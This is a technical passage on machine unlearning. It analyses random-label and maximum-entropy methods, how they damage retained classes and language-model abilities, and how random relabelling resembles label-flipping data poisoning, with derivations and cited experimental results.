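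If the output is uniform over ten classes and the drawn label is "truck", one gradient step of size one applied directly to the logits raises the probability of "truck" from 0.10 to 0.23, and later draws have to undo the change. With a step size of 0.1, the probability rises only to 0.109. The output therefore fluctuates around uniform by an amount that depends on the learning rate. Larger batches also reduce the fluctuation, because averaging over B examples with independent labels divides the variance of the label noise by B.

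An engineer who wants the uniform minimum has little reason to accept the noise from sampling labels. The softmax already computes all K probabilities, so averaging the loss exactly over all labels takes almost no more computation than evaluating it for one sampled label.

The noise can affect retained classes because they depend on the same parameters. Chen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on randomly labelled forget data also randomly shifts the other classes' decision boundaries (the inputs for which two classes tie for the highest score). The noise calculation gives a mechanism for this shift but not its size. In their CIFAR-10 test, accuracy on the retained training images fell modestly, from 99.97% to 98.49%.

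Random draws also make results vary from run to run. Researchers usually deal with this by unlearning the same trained network several times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the draws. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, point out that these repeats cannot show how much the result depends on the original network. If S is the seed for the original training and Z is a score after unlearning, then

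var(Z) = var(E[Z|S]) + E[var(Z|S)]

Repeating only the unlearning estimates the variance for a single S and leaves out the first term, so on average it understates the spread. Lanyon and colleagues recommend starting from several separately trained networks. They found the problem worst for methods with no randomness of their own, but the argument also applies to random-label unlearning.

### Fixed labels and memorisation

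If the program draws one label per example and reuses it, the proof holds only for the first pass, when every label is new and fixed labels are equivalent to fresh ones. By the second pass, the network has already trained on this photograph labelled "truck", so its output depends on the label and the expectation above no longer applies. The loss on the photograph is lowest when the network gives "truck" a probability of one, so training moves the network towards a confident wrong answer instead of a flat distribution.

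Networks can learn such pairings. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image classifiers from scratch. A small version of Google's Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, which is about chance. On ImageNet, with more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels. The researchers did not change the learning rate or any other training setting, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. They attribute the success to repetition, since the labels were "fixed and consistent across epochs" (the same on every pass) and the network began to fit them after several passes.

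They also prove that a small network can represent any labelling. For n images of d numbers each, a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights is enough. The construction works as follows:

1. Use d weights to reduce each image to a single number, chosen so that no two images get the same one, and sort the images by it.
2. Give the network n hidden units, each of which outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Put the first threshold below the first image and each later threshold between two neighbouring images.
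3. The first image now activates only the first unit, the second image activates the first two, and so on. Set the first unit's output weight so that the first image gets its label, then the second unit's weight so that the second image gets its label, and continue. A later weight never affects an earlier image.

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, this comes to 102,352 weights. The small Inception network had about 1.65 million. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiments ordinary training found weights that fit.

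Another experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues mixed true and random labels, which is closer to what unlearning does. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a random label with some probability and kept the true label otherwise. The networks fitted the whole training set perfectly at every level of corruption. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues conclude that a network can learn the real pattern from the true labels and memorise the random ones by brute force. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle. A network that can fit any labelling is not a simple model in the classical sense, yet it generalises well from true labels. For unlearning, the experiment means that a classifier can learn to call one photographed cat a truck without learning anything general about cats or trucks.

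What happens inside such a network is less clear. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) studied the first layer, whose filters respond to small patches of an image. They prove that, on average over training runs, the filters' main directions of variation line up with those of the data. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs with mean zero, and initial weights with no preferred direction. Random labels carry no information about the inputs, so only the variation in the data can give the filters a direction. They found approximately the same alignment in experiments on real photographs, with both random and true labels.

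This makes the first layer useful for other tasks. Maennel and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images with either true or random labels. In both cases, the network learned the second set faster than one starting from scratch, even after they corrected for a change in the size of the weights. With a different starting scale and number of random classes, it learned more slowly. They attribute the slowdown to the later layers, which had specialised so much in the first set of images that more of their units output zero and passed on no gradient.

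These results suggest that relabelling may leave the early layers largely intact and store the wrong answers in the later ones. That would help explain how a network can memorise false labels and keep many of its other abilities. It would also mean that much of what the network learned from the forget set is still there. But the networks in both studies started from random weights, whereas unlearning starts from a network that already gives the right answers. Unlearning also often runs for only a few passes, which may be too few to memorise anything.

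Fixed labels have a simpler flaw if the draw includes the true label. About one example in K keeps its true label by chance, and training on it reinforces what the method should remove. With ten classes and a forget set of 4,500 images, this affects about 450 images. A person who asks for a single photograph to be deleted has a one-in-ten chance that it keeps its true label. Drawing new labels on each pass avoids the problem, because a photograph that gets its true label on one pass will probably get a wrong one on the next.

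### Leaving out the true label

Graves and colleagues and Li and Ghosh use only wrong labels, so no example keeps its true label by accident. But this also moves the minimum. If c is the true label and the program draws freshly from the others, the expected loss is

−(1/(K − 1)) × Σ log pᵢ, summed over every i except c

The random-label objective is lowest when the true label has probability zero and each other label has probability 1/(K − 1). The softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the average gradient on the true label's logit, which equals the label's probability p_c, is always positive, and every step lowers that logit further.

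For ten classes, the choices lead to these outputs when training drives the forget loss to its minimum:

| How the program draws labels | Probability of the true label | Probability of the other labels | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh, from all ten | 0.10 | 0.10 each | 2.30 |
| Afresh, from the nine wrong ones | 0 | 0.11 each | 2.20 |
| Once, from all ten | 1 for about a tenth of the examples, otherwise 0 | 1 for the drawn label if it is wrong, otherwise 0 | 0 |
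| Once, from the nine wrong ones | 0 | 1 for the drawn label, otherwise 0 | 0 |

The second row looks almost like the first, but a network can avoid a photograph's correct label every time only if it can still identify that label. A network that has no information about the photograph would sometimes predict the label correctly by chance. Anyone who sees the full list of probabilities can recover the correct label by picking the one with the lowest probability.

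With two classes, there is only one wrong label to draw, so fixed and fresh labels are the same and the method trains the model to give the opposite answer. A spam filter that "forgets" a message this way learns to put it in the inbox if it is spam and in the spam folder if it is legitimate. Someone who knows the message was in the forget set can recover the original label by reversing the filter's answer.

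Below-chance accuracy can therefore mark an example as forgotten. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports accuracies on forgotten pictures of babies of 93.2% for the retrained model and 0.6% for a method called "Amnesiac". The name could refer to either method from Graves and colleagues, but the relabelling one would produce this pattern. *Unmerge* (2026), which tests unlearning on the image collections CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, also reports that relabelling can make forget examples easier to identify.

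The version from Li and Ghosh has no sampling noise, because each batch contains every wrong label exactly once. This allows a direct comparison with gradient ascent. Let v be the vector with 1 for the true label and −1/(K − 1) for each of the others. If the network spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong labels, the gradients on the logits are

all wrong labels in one batch: p_c × v

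gradient ascent: (1 − p_c) × v

Relabelling and gradient ascent push the logits in the same direction, but with different strengths. When the network gives the true label a probability of 0.99, relabelling pushes with strength 0.99 and gradient ascent with strength 0.01. When that probability has fallen to 0.01, the strengths are reversed. So relabelling weakens as the network stops predicting the true label, while gradient ascent strengthens.

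The random-label objective was still unsafe in some settings. Li and Ghosh removed between 50 and 400 MNIST images using three optimisers. With Adam, accuracy quickly fell to random guessing at all three learning rates they tried, but they saw no drop with AdaDelta. Their batches contain no sampling noise, so it cannot explain the collapse. They had no retain data to correct the damage, and Adam's rescaling can turn even a small gradient into a full-sized step.

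### Which labels would be right

When the forget set is a whole class, excluding its label is correct, because a model retrained without that class would not predict it. Choosing randomly among the other labels is still wrong. Chen and colleagues found that a retrained model assigns most images of the missing class to a few particular classes, and that these images lie near the edges of those groups. A model trained without cats would presumably classify most cats as dogs and few as trucks.

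Chen and colleagues therefore replace the random label with the nearest wrong one. They change the pixels of each forget image in the direction that raises the loss for its true label, check which class the original network assigns to the altered image, and use that class as the new label.

*MUSO* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for linear models with more parameters than training examples, relabelling can exactly reproduce the model retrained without the forget examples. In linear regression, suppose that training starts from zero weights and that no training input is a linear combination of the others. Gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and exactly one set of weights of that form fits all the labels. The retrained model's weights have that form, and they fit every label once each forget example is relabelled with that model's prediction.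 Continued training on the whole dataset can therefore converge only to those weights.

But these labels come from the retrained model, which unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. For ordinary neural networks, Yang and colleagues alternate between updating the labels and updating the model, and they report better results than other relabelling methods.

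## How flattening outputs damages retained abilities

Flattening a classifier's output for one photograph of a cat can also flatten its output for photographs of other cats, because the same weights produce both. For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the size of the effect.

### How one step spreads to other examples

A linear softmax classifier multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W to get the logits, z = Wx, and then applies the softmax. With uniform cross-entropy as the forget loss, the gradient on the logits of a forget input x_f is p − 1/K, where p is the classifier's current output for x_f. The gradient on W is that vector times the input, so one step of size η gives

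W_new = W − η(p − 1/K)x_fᵀ

Multiplying both sides by a retained input x_r gives the change in its logits:

z_new(x_r) − z(x_r) = −η(x_f · x_r)(p − 1/K)

The dot product x_f · x_r measures how similar the two inputs are. For inputs of unit length, it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, η is 1, and two photographs of cats, one to be forgotten and one retained, have a similarity of 0.8. The classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.91 for both photographs and gives each of the other nine classes 0.01. A step on the forget photograph lowers its "cat" logit by 0.81 and raises the other nine by 0.09. The retained photograph's logits move 0.8 times as far, so "cat" falls by 0.648 and the others rise by 0.072. In one step, its probability of "cat" drops from 0.91 to 0.83, almost as far as the forget photograph's, which drops to 0.80.

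The table repeats the calculation for other similarity values. The last column shows the result if training continues on the forget photograph alone until the model's output for it is uniform.

| Similarity to the forget photograph | Probability of "cat" after one step | Probability of "cat" once the forget output is uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the forget photograph itself) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
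| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

At a similarity of 0.8, the classifier ends up giving the retained photograph a probability of 0.21 for "cat" and about 0.09 for each other class. Its answer is still right, so its accuracy is unchanged, but it has lost most of its confidence. Measuring accuracy alone can therefore miss this kind of damage until some further change makes the answer wrong.

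The harm is to retained examples of the same class as the forgotten ones. If the retained photograph shows a dog, the same step lowers its "cat" logit and raises its "dog" logit, so the probability of "dog" rises from 0.910 to 0.915. Retained dogs lose this protection when the forget set is drawn at random from all the classes, because it then contains dogs too.

A retain loss counteracts the forget loss only weakly at first. In the example, the forget step lowers the retained photograph's "cat" logit by 0.648, while an equally weighted retain step on that photograph raises it by 1 − 0.91 = 0.09. The retain step grows only as the probability of the correct answer falls, so accuracy should drop early in training and then recover.

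The last layer of most neural networks is a linear classifier like this one, except that its inputs are features computed by the earlier layers. A small step on the whole network also changes the retained logits by a similarity multiplied by p − 1/K, but the similarity is now a matrix that measures how much the outputs for the forget and retained examples depend on the same parameters. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can also change the features so that forget and retained examples look less alike. *RULER* found signs of this in networks for tabular data. In its tests of removing 1% of the records, imitating a random teacher moved those records further from the retain set than any of the four other unlearning methods did.

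### A uniform output for everything

The forget loss doesn't penalize a network for flattening its outputs on all inputs instead of only on the forget set. For example, setting all the weights and biases in the last layer to zero makes every logit zero, so the output is uniform for any input. This minimizes the forget loss but leaves the classifier useless.

A large forget set can force a linear classifier without bias terms to give uniform outputs on every input. If the classifier gives exactly equal logits to all classes on every forget input, it does the same on any weighted sum of those inputs. Once the forget set contains as many linearly independent inputs as there are features, every possible input is such a sum. A deep network can avoid this by changing its features, but the forget loss does not reward that change.

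In *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition*, Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) define a *uniform learner* as a training procedure that always returns a model that gives every class equal probability on every input. They prove that one exists for any network that ends in a linear layer (with or without bias terms) and a softmax, which covers most classifiers in use. Their proof sets all of the linear layer's parameters to zero, so the softmax receives the same value for every class.

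Ashiq and colleagues want to protect people from harmful predictions about their images. For example, someone posts a photograph of a harmless birthmark online, and a compression error distorts it. A health insurer runs the photograph through a freely downloadable skin classifier. The classifier confidently labels it as melanoma, and the insurer refuses to cover the person. Retraining the classifier without the photograph wouldn't help, because the new classifier would probably make the same prediction. The researchers therefore want uniform outputs on such images, and they state that their method is "not an unlearning algorithm". It doesn't try to match a retrained model, and they don't mind if an attacker can tell which images it protects. But it uses the same two losses as maximum-entropy unlearning, so its effect on other images is relevant here.

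### The Pareto objective and its bounds

The method minimises

θ × (forget loss) + (1 − θ) × (retain loss)

where θ lies between 0 and 1, the forget loss is the KL divergence from uniform, and the retain loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Both are sums over examples. A minimum of this objective is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other weights lower one loss without raising the other. If such weights existed, they would also lower the weighted sum, which contradicts its being at a minimum. The result says nothing about how good the compromise is, and it applies only if training actually reaches a minimum.

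Ashiq and colleagues prove two bounds on the compromise. The first limits how far the forget outputs can be from uniform. A uniform learner has a forget loss of zero and a retain loss of log K on each of the n retained examples. The best model can't have a higher total than that, so θ times its forget loss is at most (1 − θ)n log K. A standard inequality between KL divergence and differences in probability then gives

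largest difference from 1/K on the forget set ≤ √(2 × ((1 − θ)/θ) × n log K)

The bound is correct but very loose. With 45,000 retained images, ten classes and θ = 0.75, it is about 263, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1, θ would have to be at least 0.99999995, which leaves the retain loss almost no weight. Ashiq and colleagues note that such a high θ is sufficient for uniformity but not necessary, and they get fairly flat outputs with much lower values.

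The second bound concerns the retained examples. It compares the retain loss at a given θ with the retain loss at θ = 0, where nothing pushes towards uniformity:

difference in retain loss ≤ O(λC²θ + C²θ²)

C is the maximum length of the weight vector, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The O notation omits constant factors. The proof assumes that the gradients and second derivatives of both losses change at a limited rate as the weights change. It also requires λ to exceed a threshold that depends on the other constants, although Ashiq and colleagues drop this condition for plain fine-tuning. It doesn't assume that the losses are convex, since that assumption would rule out neural networks.

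This is an upper limit on the harm, so it doesn't prove that any harm must occur. It also applies to the loss on the training data, not to accuracy on new images. It does show that the harm disappears as θ approaches zero, and the limit is lower for networks with small weights.

### Measured losses in image classifiers

Ashiq and colleagues measure flatness by *confidence distance*, the highest class probability minus 1/K, averaged over the forget set. It is zero for uniform outputs. Their standard setting is θ = 0.75. In the table, SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, the ResNets are convolutional networks of increasing depth, and ViT-B is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches.

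| Dataset and network | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after | Confidence distance before | Confidence distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet50 | 94.8% | 94.4% | 0.980 | 0.280 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 95.3% | 83.1% | 0.898 | 0.377 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 95.2% | 90.0% | 0.900 | 0.270 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 78.3% | 65.5% | 0.902 | 0.298 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B | 91.2% | 88.6% | 0.972 | 0.074 |
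| TinyImageNet, ViT-B | 91.7% | 88.3% | 0.822 | 0.037 |

The abstract calls the accuracy losses marginal, which is fair for SVHN but not for CIFAR-100, where ResNet50 lost 12.8 points. Even then, ResNet50's outputs were far from uniform, since a confidence distance of 0.298 with 100 classes means an average top probability of about 0.31. The transformers produced much flatter outputs and lost less accuracy, so the loss depends heavily on the network.

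Removing the data did not cause these losses. The CIFAR-100 ResNet50 that Ashiq and colleagues retrained without the forget set had the same test accuracy as the original, 78.3%. *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) adds theoretical support by analyzing a method that aims to match the retrained model. The method continues training the original model on the retain set until it is close to the best fit, then adds a little random noise. If the forget data resembles the rest, the method can remove a fixed fraction of the training set while keeping the error below a chosen level, and that fraction doesn't shrink as the model grows. The theory assumes that the training loss has a single global minimum, which is not true of deep networks, so it is only suggestive here.

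The accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 also seems larger than the task requires. In single runs of the same network, θ = 0.25 gave a test accuracy of 77.5% and a confidence distance of 0.252, both better than the 65.5% and 0.298 at θ = 0.75. Accuracy on the retained training images was also higher at θ = 0.25. The run at θ = 0.75 therefore wasn't close to Pareto optimal, and training must have stopped well short of the minimum that the theory describes. These results warrant some caution because the table's CIFAR-100 entry for θ = 0 repeats the numbers from an MNIST experiment.

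Accuracy dropped early and then recovered, as the calculation for the retained cat suggests. The CIFAR-10 ResNet50's test accuracy fell from 95.2% to 66.4% after ten passes, then rose to 85.3% after thirty. Ashiq and colleagues similarly explain that the forget gradient dominates at first because the network already fits the retain data, and the retain gradient takes over once accuracy has fallen. With more training, the large networks regained accuracy but became confident on the forget images again, so the engineer has to stop training at the right moment. A much smaller network, ResNet8, returned to about its original 90.9% accuracy after 100 passes and still had a confidence distance of only 0.245 on the forget set.

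Logistic regression, a linear softmax classifier, was the simplest model in the experiments. Its test accuracy on MNIST fell from 91.8% to 87.7%, while a ResNet18 on the same digits improved by one percentage point. On a harder set of handwritten Japanese characters, logistic regression couldn't reach uniform outputs on the forget set. Ashiq and colleagues conclude that a model must be large enough to generalise well before it can flatten some outputs without losing much accuracy. This fits the linear calculation, since a linear classifier can't change its features to separate the forget examples from their neighbours.

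There is also evidence that flattening can reduce confidence without reducing accuracy. After flattening, the ResNet18 on MNIST classified over 99% of the retained images correctly, but its average top probability on them was about 0.60. Before flattening, its average top probability on the forget images, which were also training data, was about 0.98. A user who relies on the classifier's probabilities, for instance to decide which cases a person should check, would notice a large difference that the accuracy figures don't show.

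Ashiq and colleagues report that accuracy and confidence remained high on the test images closest to the forget set. Similarity to the forget set therefore doesn't by itself determine how much unlearning damages a deep network's performance on a retained image.

### Whole classes and scattered examples

The incompetent-teacher method trains the network to copy an untrained network on the forget set, which gives nearly the same target as a uniform distribution. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) tested it under the name Bad Teacher in *Representation Unlearning*. In one set of experiments, they removed whole classes (one from CIFAR-10, five from CIFAR-100 and ten from Tiny ImageNet) and measured retained accuracy on test images. In the other, they removed a random 10% of the training images and measured retained accuracy on the remaining training images.

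| What they removed | Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole classes | Retraining | 94.1% | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Whole classes | Fine-tuning on retain data only | 91.3% | 69.0% | 55.8% |
| Whole classes | Incompetent teacher | 92.8% | 67.2% | 56.0% |
| Random 10% | Retraining | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random 10% | Fine-tuning on retain data only | 98.2% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
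| Random 10% | Incompetent teacher | 88.7% | 71.5% | 78.3% |

When whole classes were unlearned on CIFAR-100, the incompetent-teacher method scored 67.2%, which is 7.2 points below the retrained model. Fine-tuning, which has no forget loss, still ended 5.4 points below the retrained model. On the other two datasets, fine-tuning did worse than the incompetent teacher or about the same. Most of the damage in these runs could therefore come from the extra training itself rather than from the flattening, for example because the learning rate was too high. The comparison isn't exact, because the incompetent-teacher method also trains the network to copy the original model on the retain set, while fine-tuning uses the true labels.

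Further training can't explain the results for random removal, because fine-tuning lost only about two points while the incompetent teacher lost between 11 and 29. The shared-feature account predicts this contrast between removing a class and removing random examples. If the forget set is every picture of a cat, flattening does the most harm on other cat pictures, which the network is supposed to forget too. If the forget set is a random 10% of the data, many images of the same class as each forget image are retained, so the network has to be uncertain about one cat and confident about another that looks just like it.

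Almudévar and Ortega also measured how far each network's predictions on test images were from those of the retrained network, with zero being a perfect match. For random removal on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning scored 1.43 and the incompetent teacher 3.28, so the damage extended to test images. They ran the incompetent teacher as a baseline for their own method, and more careful tuning might improve its results. They used five random seeds, and the differences for random removal are much too large to be chance.

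### Words that every sentence needs

A language model's last layer is also a linear softmax classifier. Its input is the vector of features the model computes from the preceding text, and it has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. In "Her father worked as a civil engineer", the model predicts "as" from general patterns of English, and it computes similar features at that point whoever the sentence is about.

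If the forget loss covers every token, the formula for the retained logits also applies to common words such as "as". The logit for "as" falls in every sentence with similar features at that point, including sentences about other people's fathers. Because common words appear in almost every text, this damage can spread much further than the damage from flattening a rare name.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* that treating all tokens alike can suppress function words such as "the" and "of", and harm both coherence and general ability. Their method and the one in *What Should LLMs Forget* flatten the outputs only for tokens that carry the facts. Zhai and colleagues also tried several targets for the logits and found the uniform one too strict, because it distorted the model's normal pattern of scores.

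Zhai and colleagues tested the method from Entesari and colleagues, which pushes the logits of the full vocabulary towards equality, on a 5% TOFU forget set. With Llama-2-7B, model utility fell from 0.63 to 0.51 and fluency from 0.86 to 0.48. A model retrained without the forget set scored 0.63 and 0.89. The truth ratio (converted so that higher is better) fell from 0.46 to 0.35 on the other invented authors, but rose slightly on real authors and by 0.08 on world facts. Features and tokens shared with the forget set would be expected to cause this damage to fluency and to the most similar material.

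With Llama-3.1-8B, however, the same method lowered utility only from 0.63 to 0.57 and fluency from 0.85 to 0.81. These are small losses for a method that Zhai and colleagues present as wasteful, so the harm from flattening common tokens can't be the same in every case. The settings they chose for a competing method may also have contributed to the harm to Llama-2-7B.

The strongest evidence against the argument is that Yuan and colleagues found stable utility on TOFU, even though their loss also flattens the question tokens. The retain set may explain this, because its questions often have the same wording as the forget questions. The retain loss therefore trains the model on the same words that the forget loss flattens. An engineer who wants to remove a news article and has only encyclopedia entries as retain data wouldn't have this advantage.

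Yuan and colleagues also made the test harder by sending deletion requests one after another. In one series, each of nine requests removed 10% of the original authors, leaving 10% at the end. The retain set shrank with every request because it contained only authors not yet selected for removal. Maximum-entropy unlearning kept utility high throughout. In a series of 1% requests, utility dropped to almost zero at some point with methods based on gradient ascent and on negative preference optimization (NPO), the slowed form of gradient ascent from Zhang, Lin and colleagues.

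### Real people and general abilities

Yuan and colleagues also tested methods on facts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned in its original training, a setting closer to real use than TOFU. They chose 20 real people whom the model knew well, with 20 questions about each, and used the model's own answers as the forget set. They used another 20 people as retain data. To measure how well the model kept closely related knowledge, they tested it on 20 more people who were in neither set. Five standard tests, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), TriviaQA (short factual questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), measured more distant abilities.

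The table shows the methods that don't teach the model a fixed reply such as "I don't know". Each uses the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The average covers all five general tests.

| Method | Neighbour utility | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Average of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.615 | 0.638 | 0.511 | 0.755 | 0.566 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.244 | 0.588 | 0.074 | 0.271 | 0.368 |
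| NPO | 0.214 | 0.535 | 0.000 | 0.693 | 0.391 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.490 | 0.625 | 0.485 | 0.695 | 0.529 |

Maximum entropy did much better than the other two methods overall, and it also had the highest forget efficacy, at 0.93 compared with 0.90 for gradient ascent and 0.68 for NPO. Yuan and colleagues suggest that performance on TriviaQA collapsed under the other methods because its short questions and answers closely resemble the forget set. If so, the effects of maximum-entropy unlearning spread less to questions of the same form.

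But it still lowered scores on all five general tests and reduced neighbour utility by a fifth, even though the retain set was as large as the forget set and of the same kind. The neighbours in the evaluation were people the retain loss had never covered. This makes the result more realistic than the stable utility on TOFU, because no retain set includes examples of everything that resembles the forget set.

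Similarity to the forget set partly explains which abilities were damaged. Performance fell most on questions about people similar to those in the forget set, and only slightly on MMLU's broad questions. But similarity doesn't explain why the score on GSM8K's arithmetic word problems fell six points, more than four times the drop on MMLU, since those problems have little to do with biographies. A possible reason is that a GSM8K answer is a long chain of written steps, where one bad token can ruin the result, while an MMLU answer is a choice from a short list.

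Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared related and unrelated abilities more directly in small models. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then used maximum-entropy unlearning to remove the Korean, with a retain loss on English. Across a range of learning rates, the loss on English text rose from 4.94 to at most 4.99. They trained another model on arithmetic and removed multiplication and division while trying to retain addition and subtraction. Accuracy on the removed operations fell to 1.3%, but accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 87.5% to about 80%, and to almost zero at the highest learning rate.

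English and Korean use different scripts and mostly different words, while all four operations use the same digits and similar word problems. The results therefore fit the shared-feature account well, and they also show that the learning rate matters a lot when the abilities are close. Even so, 80% was better than the 62% that Lee and colleagues got from a method that scrambles the model's internal features instead of its outputs.

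### Training without retain data

All the maximum-entropy runs described so far in this section use retain data, so they don't show what the forget loss does alone. The closest to that is a CIFAR-10 ResNet50 that Ashiq and colleagues trained at θ = 0.95, which gives the retain loss a weight of only 0.05. The network classified 10.7% of the retained images correctly, about the same as guessing, compared with 56.8% at θ = 0.85. Its outputs on the forget set at 0.95 were not uniform, with an average top probability of about 0.27, so it lost its retained accuracy without fully meeting the forget target. On CIFAR-100, retained accuracy was higher at θ = 0.95 (40.8%) than at 0.85 (21.2%). These are single runs, and accuracy does not decline smoothly as θ rises.

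Random labels provide indirect evidence, because training on freshly drawn ones acts on average like training with uniform cross-entropy. In the CIFAR-10 test by Chen and colleagues, random relabelling without retain data lowered accuracy on the retained training images by only about 1.5 points. However, they were removing a whole class, which is easier, and a short run with small steps can stop before the damage spreads. Unlearning without retain data therefore does not necessarily ruin a classifier, but nothing in the loss stops the damage if training continues.

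Other methods that don't use retain data vary just as widely in retained accuracy. In the class-removal tests by Almudévar and Ortega, the original CIFAR-100 network had a retained accuracy of 73.8%. Relabelling each forget image with its nearest wrong class left 52.5%, and a method that uses artificially generated noise left 1.2%. Their method kept 69.3%. It leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small layer just before the classifier. When that layer is trained, a penalty discourages moving the weight vectors of the retained classes, which stand in for the missing images.

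## Random labels as label noise and their likeness to data poisoning

In a label-flipping attack, someone damages a model by putting wrong labels into its training data. For example, a contractor hired to label photographs might mark some cats as trucks. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses this situation as a test case, since a contractor can change the labels but not the images.

Random-label unlearning trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, just as label-flipping data poisoning trains it on wrong labels for the poisoned examples. In both cases, the optimiser minimises −log p(wrong label) on a photograph, and the loss doesn't depend on who chose the label or why.

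A data poisoning attacker wants the model to fail and picks the wrong labels that do the most harm, whereas an engineer using random-label unlearning wants to keep the model's accuracy and draws the labels at random. Unlike the attacker's victim, who unknowingly trains on the wrong labels to the end, the engineer knows exactly which labels are wrong, can stop at any time, and can finish with a few passes over clean retain data.

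Random-label unlearning can mislabel the same share of the data as a poisoning attack. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) simulated an attack on CIFAR-10 by flipping the labels of up to 5,000 of its 50,000 training images, or 10%. Forget sets in unlearning experiments are often 10% of the training data too, though one person's deletion request would usually cover far fewer images.

### What one wrong label does to similar photographs

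The linear classifier from the previous section shows how a wrong label spreads. The forget photograph and the retained photograph both show cats and have a similarity of 0.8. The classifier initially gives each a probability of 0.91 for "cat".

If the program draws the label "truck" for the forget photograph, the gradient on its logits is 0.91 for "cat", −0.99 for "truck" and 0.01 for each other class. The retained photograph's logits move 0.8 times as far, so its "cat" logit falls by 0.728 and its "truck" logit rises by 0.792. The margin of "cat" over "truck", the difference between their logits, falls by 1.52, from 4.51 to 2.99. A flattening step reduces it by only 0.72.

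| Class | Probability before the step | After a flattening step | After a step with the label "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.910 | 0.831 | 0.812 |
| Truck | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| Each other class | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

The two steps lower the probability of "cat" by similar amounts, but flattening spreads the lost probability over nine classes, while the random label moves much of it to "truck".

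A random label can also harm retained photographs of other classes. If the retained photograph shows a dog, labelling the forget photograph "truck" reduces the margin between the dog photograph's "dog" and "truck" logits by 0.80. Flattening doesn't change this margin because it raises both logits equally.

If the label stays "truck" and training continues on the forget photograph alone, the classifier labels the retained cat photograph "truck" after four steps. With flattening, "cat" remains the most likely class for the retained photograph throughout this example.

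Redrawing the label at every step removes this difference on average. The margin falls by 1.52 if the new label is "truck", falls by 0.72 if it is one of the eight other wrong classes, and rises by 0.08 if it is "cat". Averaged over all ten labels, the margin falls by 0.72, the same as for flattening. Errors therefore gather in particular classes only when the labels do not average out. This can happen because the program never redraws them, because a retained photograph has only a few relabelled neighbours, or because someone gave all the neighbours the same wrong label.

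### Why flips between two classes do more harm

In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) simulated a poisoning attack that picks pairs of classes and swaps some of the labels within each pair, for instance relabelling some cats as trucks and some trucks as cats. Their network had 1.8 million parameters and reached 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with clean labels. The attack lowered its accuracy by 10% on average. They state that swapping labels within pairs is more effective than inserting random ones.

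*Corrective Machine Unlearning* also cites a theoretical result that random label flips reduce accuracy most when they involve only two classes. The result concerns the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible classifier for a given distribution of images and labels, so it doesn't depend on the details of any network.

The linear example shows why. Suppose ten relabelled cats each have a similarity of 0.8 to the retained cat, and the classifier takes one step on their average gradient. If all ten are labelled "truck", the margin of "cat" over "truck" falls by 1.52. If many relabelled cats are instead spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the same margin falls by only 0.81.

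If a network learns how often each label occurs, wrong labels are more likely to change its prediction when they all belong to one class than when they are spread over many. If 10% of the cats are labelled "truck" and the rest are labelled correctly, "cat" is nine times as common as "truck". If the same number of wrong labels is spread evenly over nine classes, "cat" is 81 times as common as any of them. An attacker who swaps the labels of cats and trucks can make "truck" the most common label for cats by flipping just over half of them, whereas evenly spread wrong labels would have to cover more than 90% of the cats before "cat" stopped being the most common.

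By this measure, evenly spread random labels are the mildest way to mislabel a given number of photographs. Boundary shrinking, an unlearning method from Chen and colleagues, is less mild because it gives each forget image its nearest wrong class, which would probably label many cats as dogs. Those labels may be closer to a retrained model's answers when the engineer removes all the cats, but they look more like a poisoning attack when most cats remain in the retain set.

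### The noise rate during unlearning

If an engineer draws labels from all K classes for a fraction f of the training data, the share of wrong labels is

noise rate = f × (K − 1)/K

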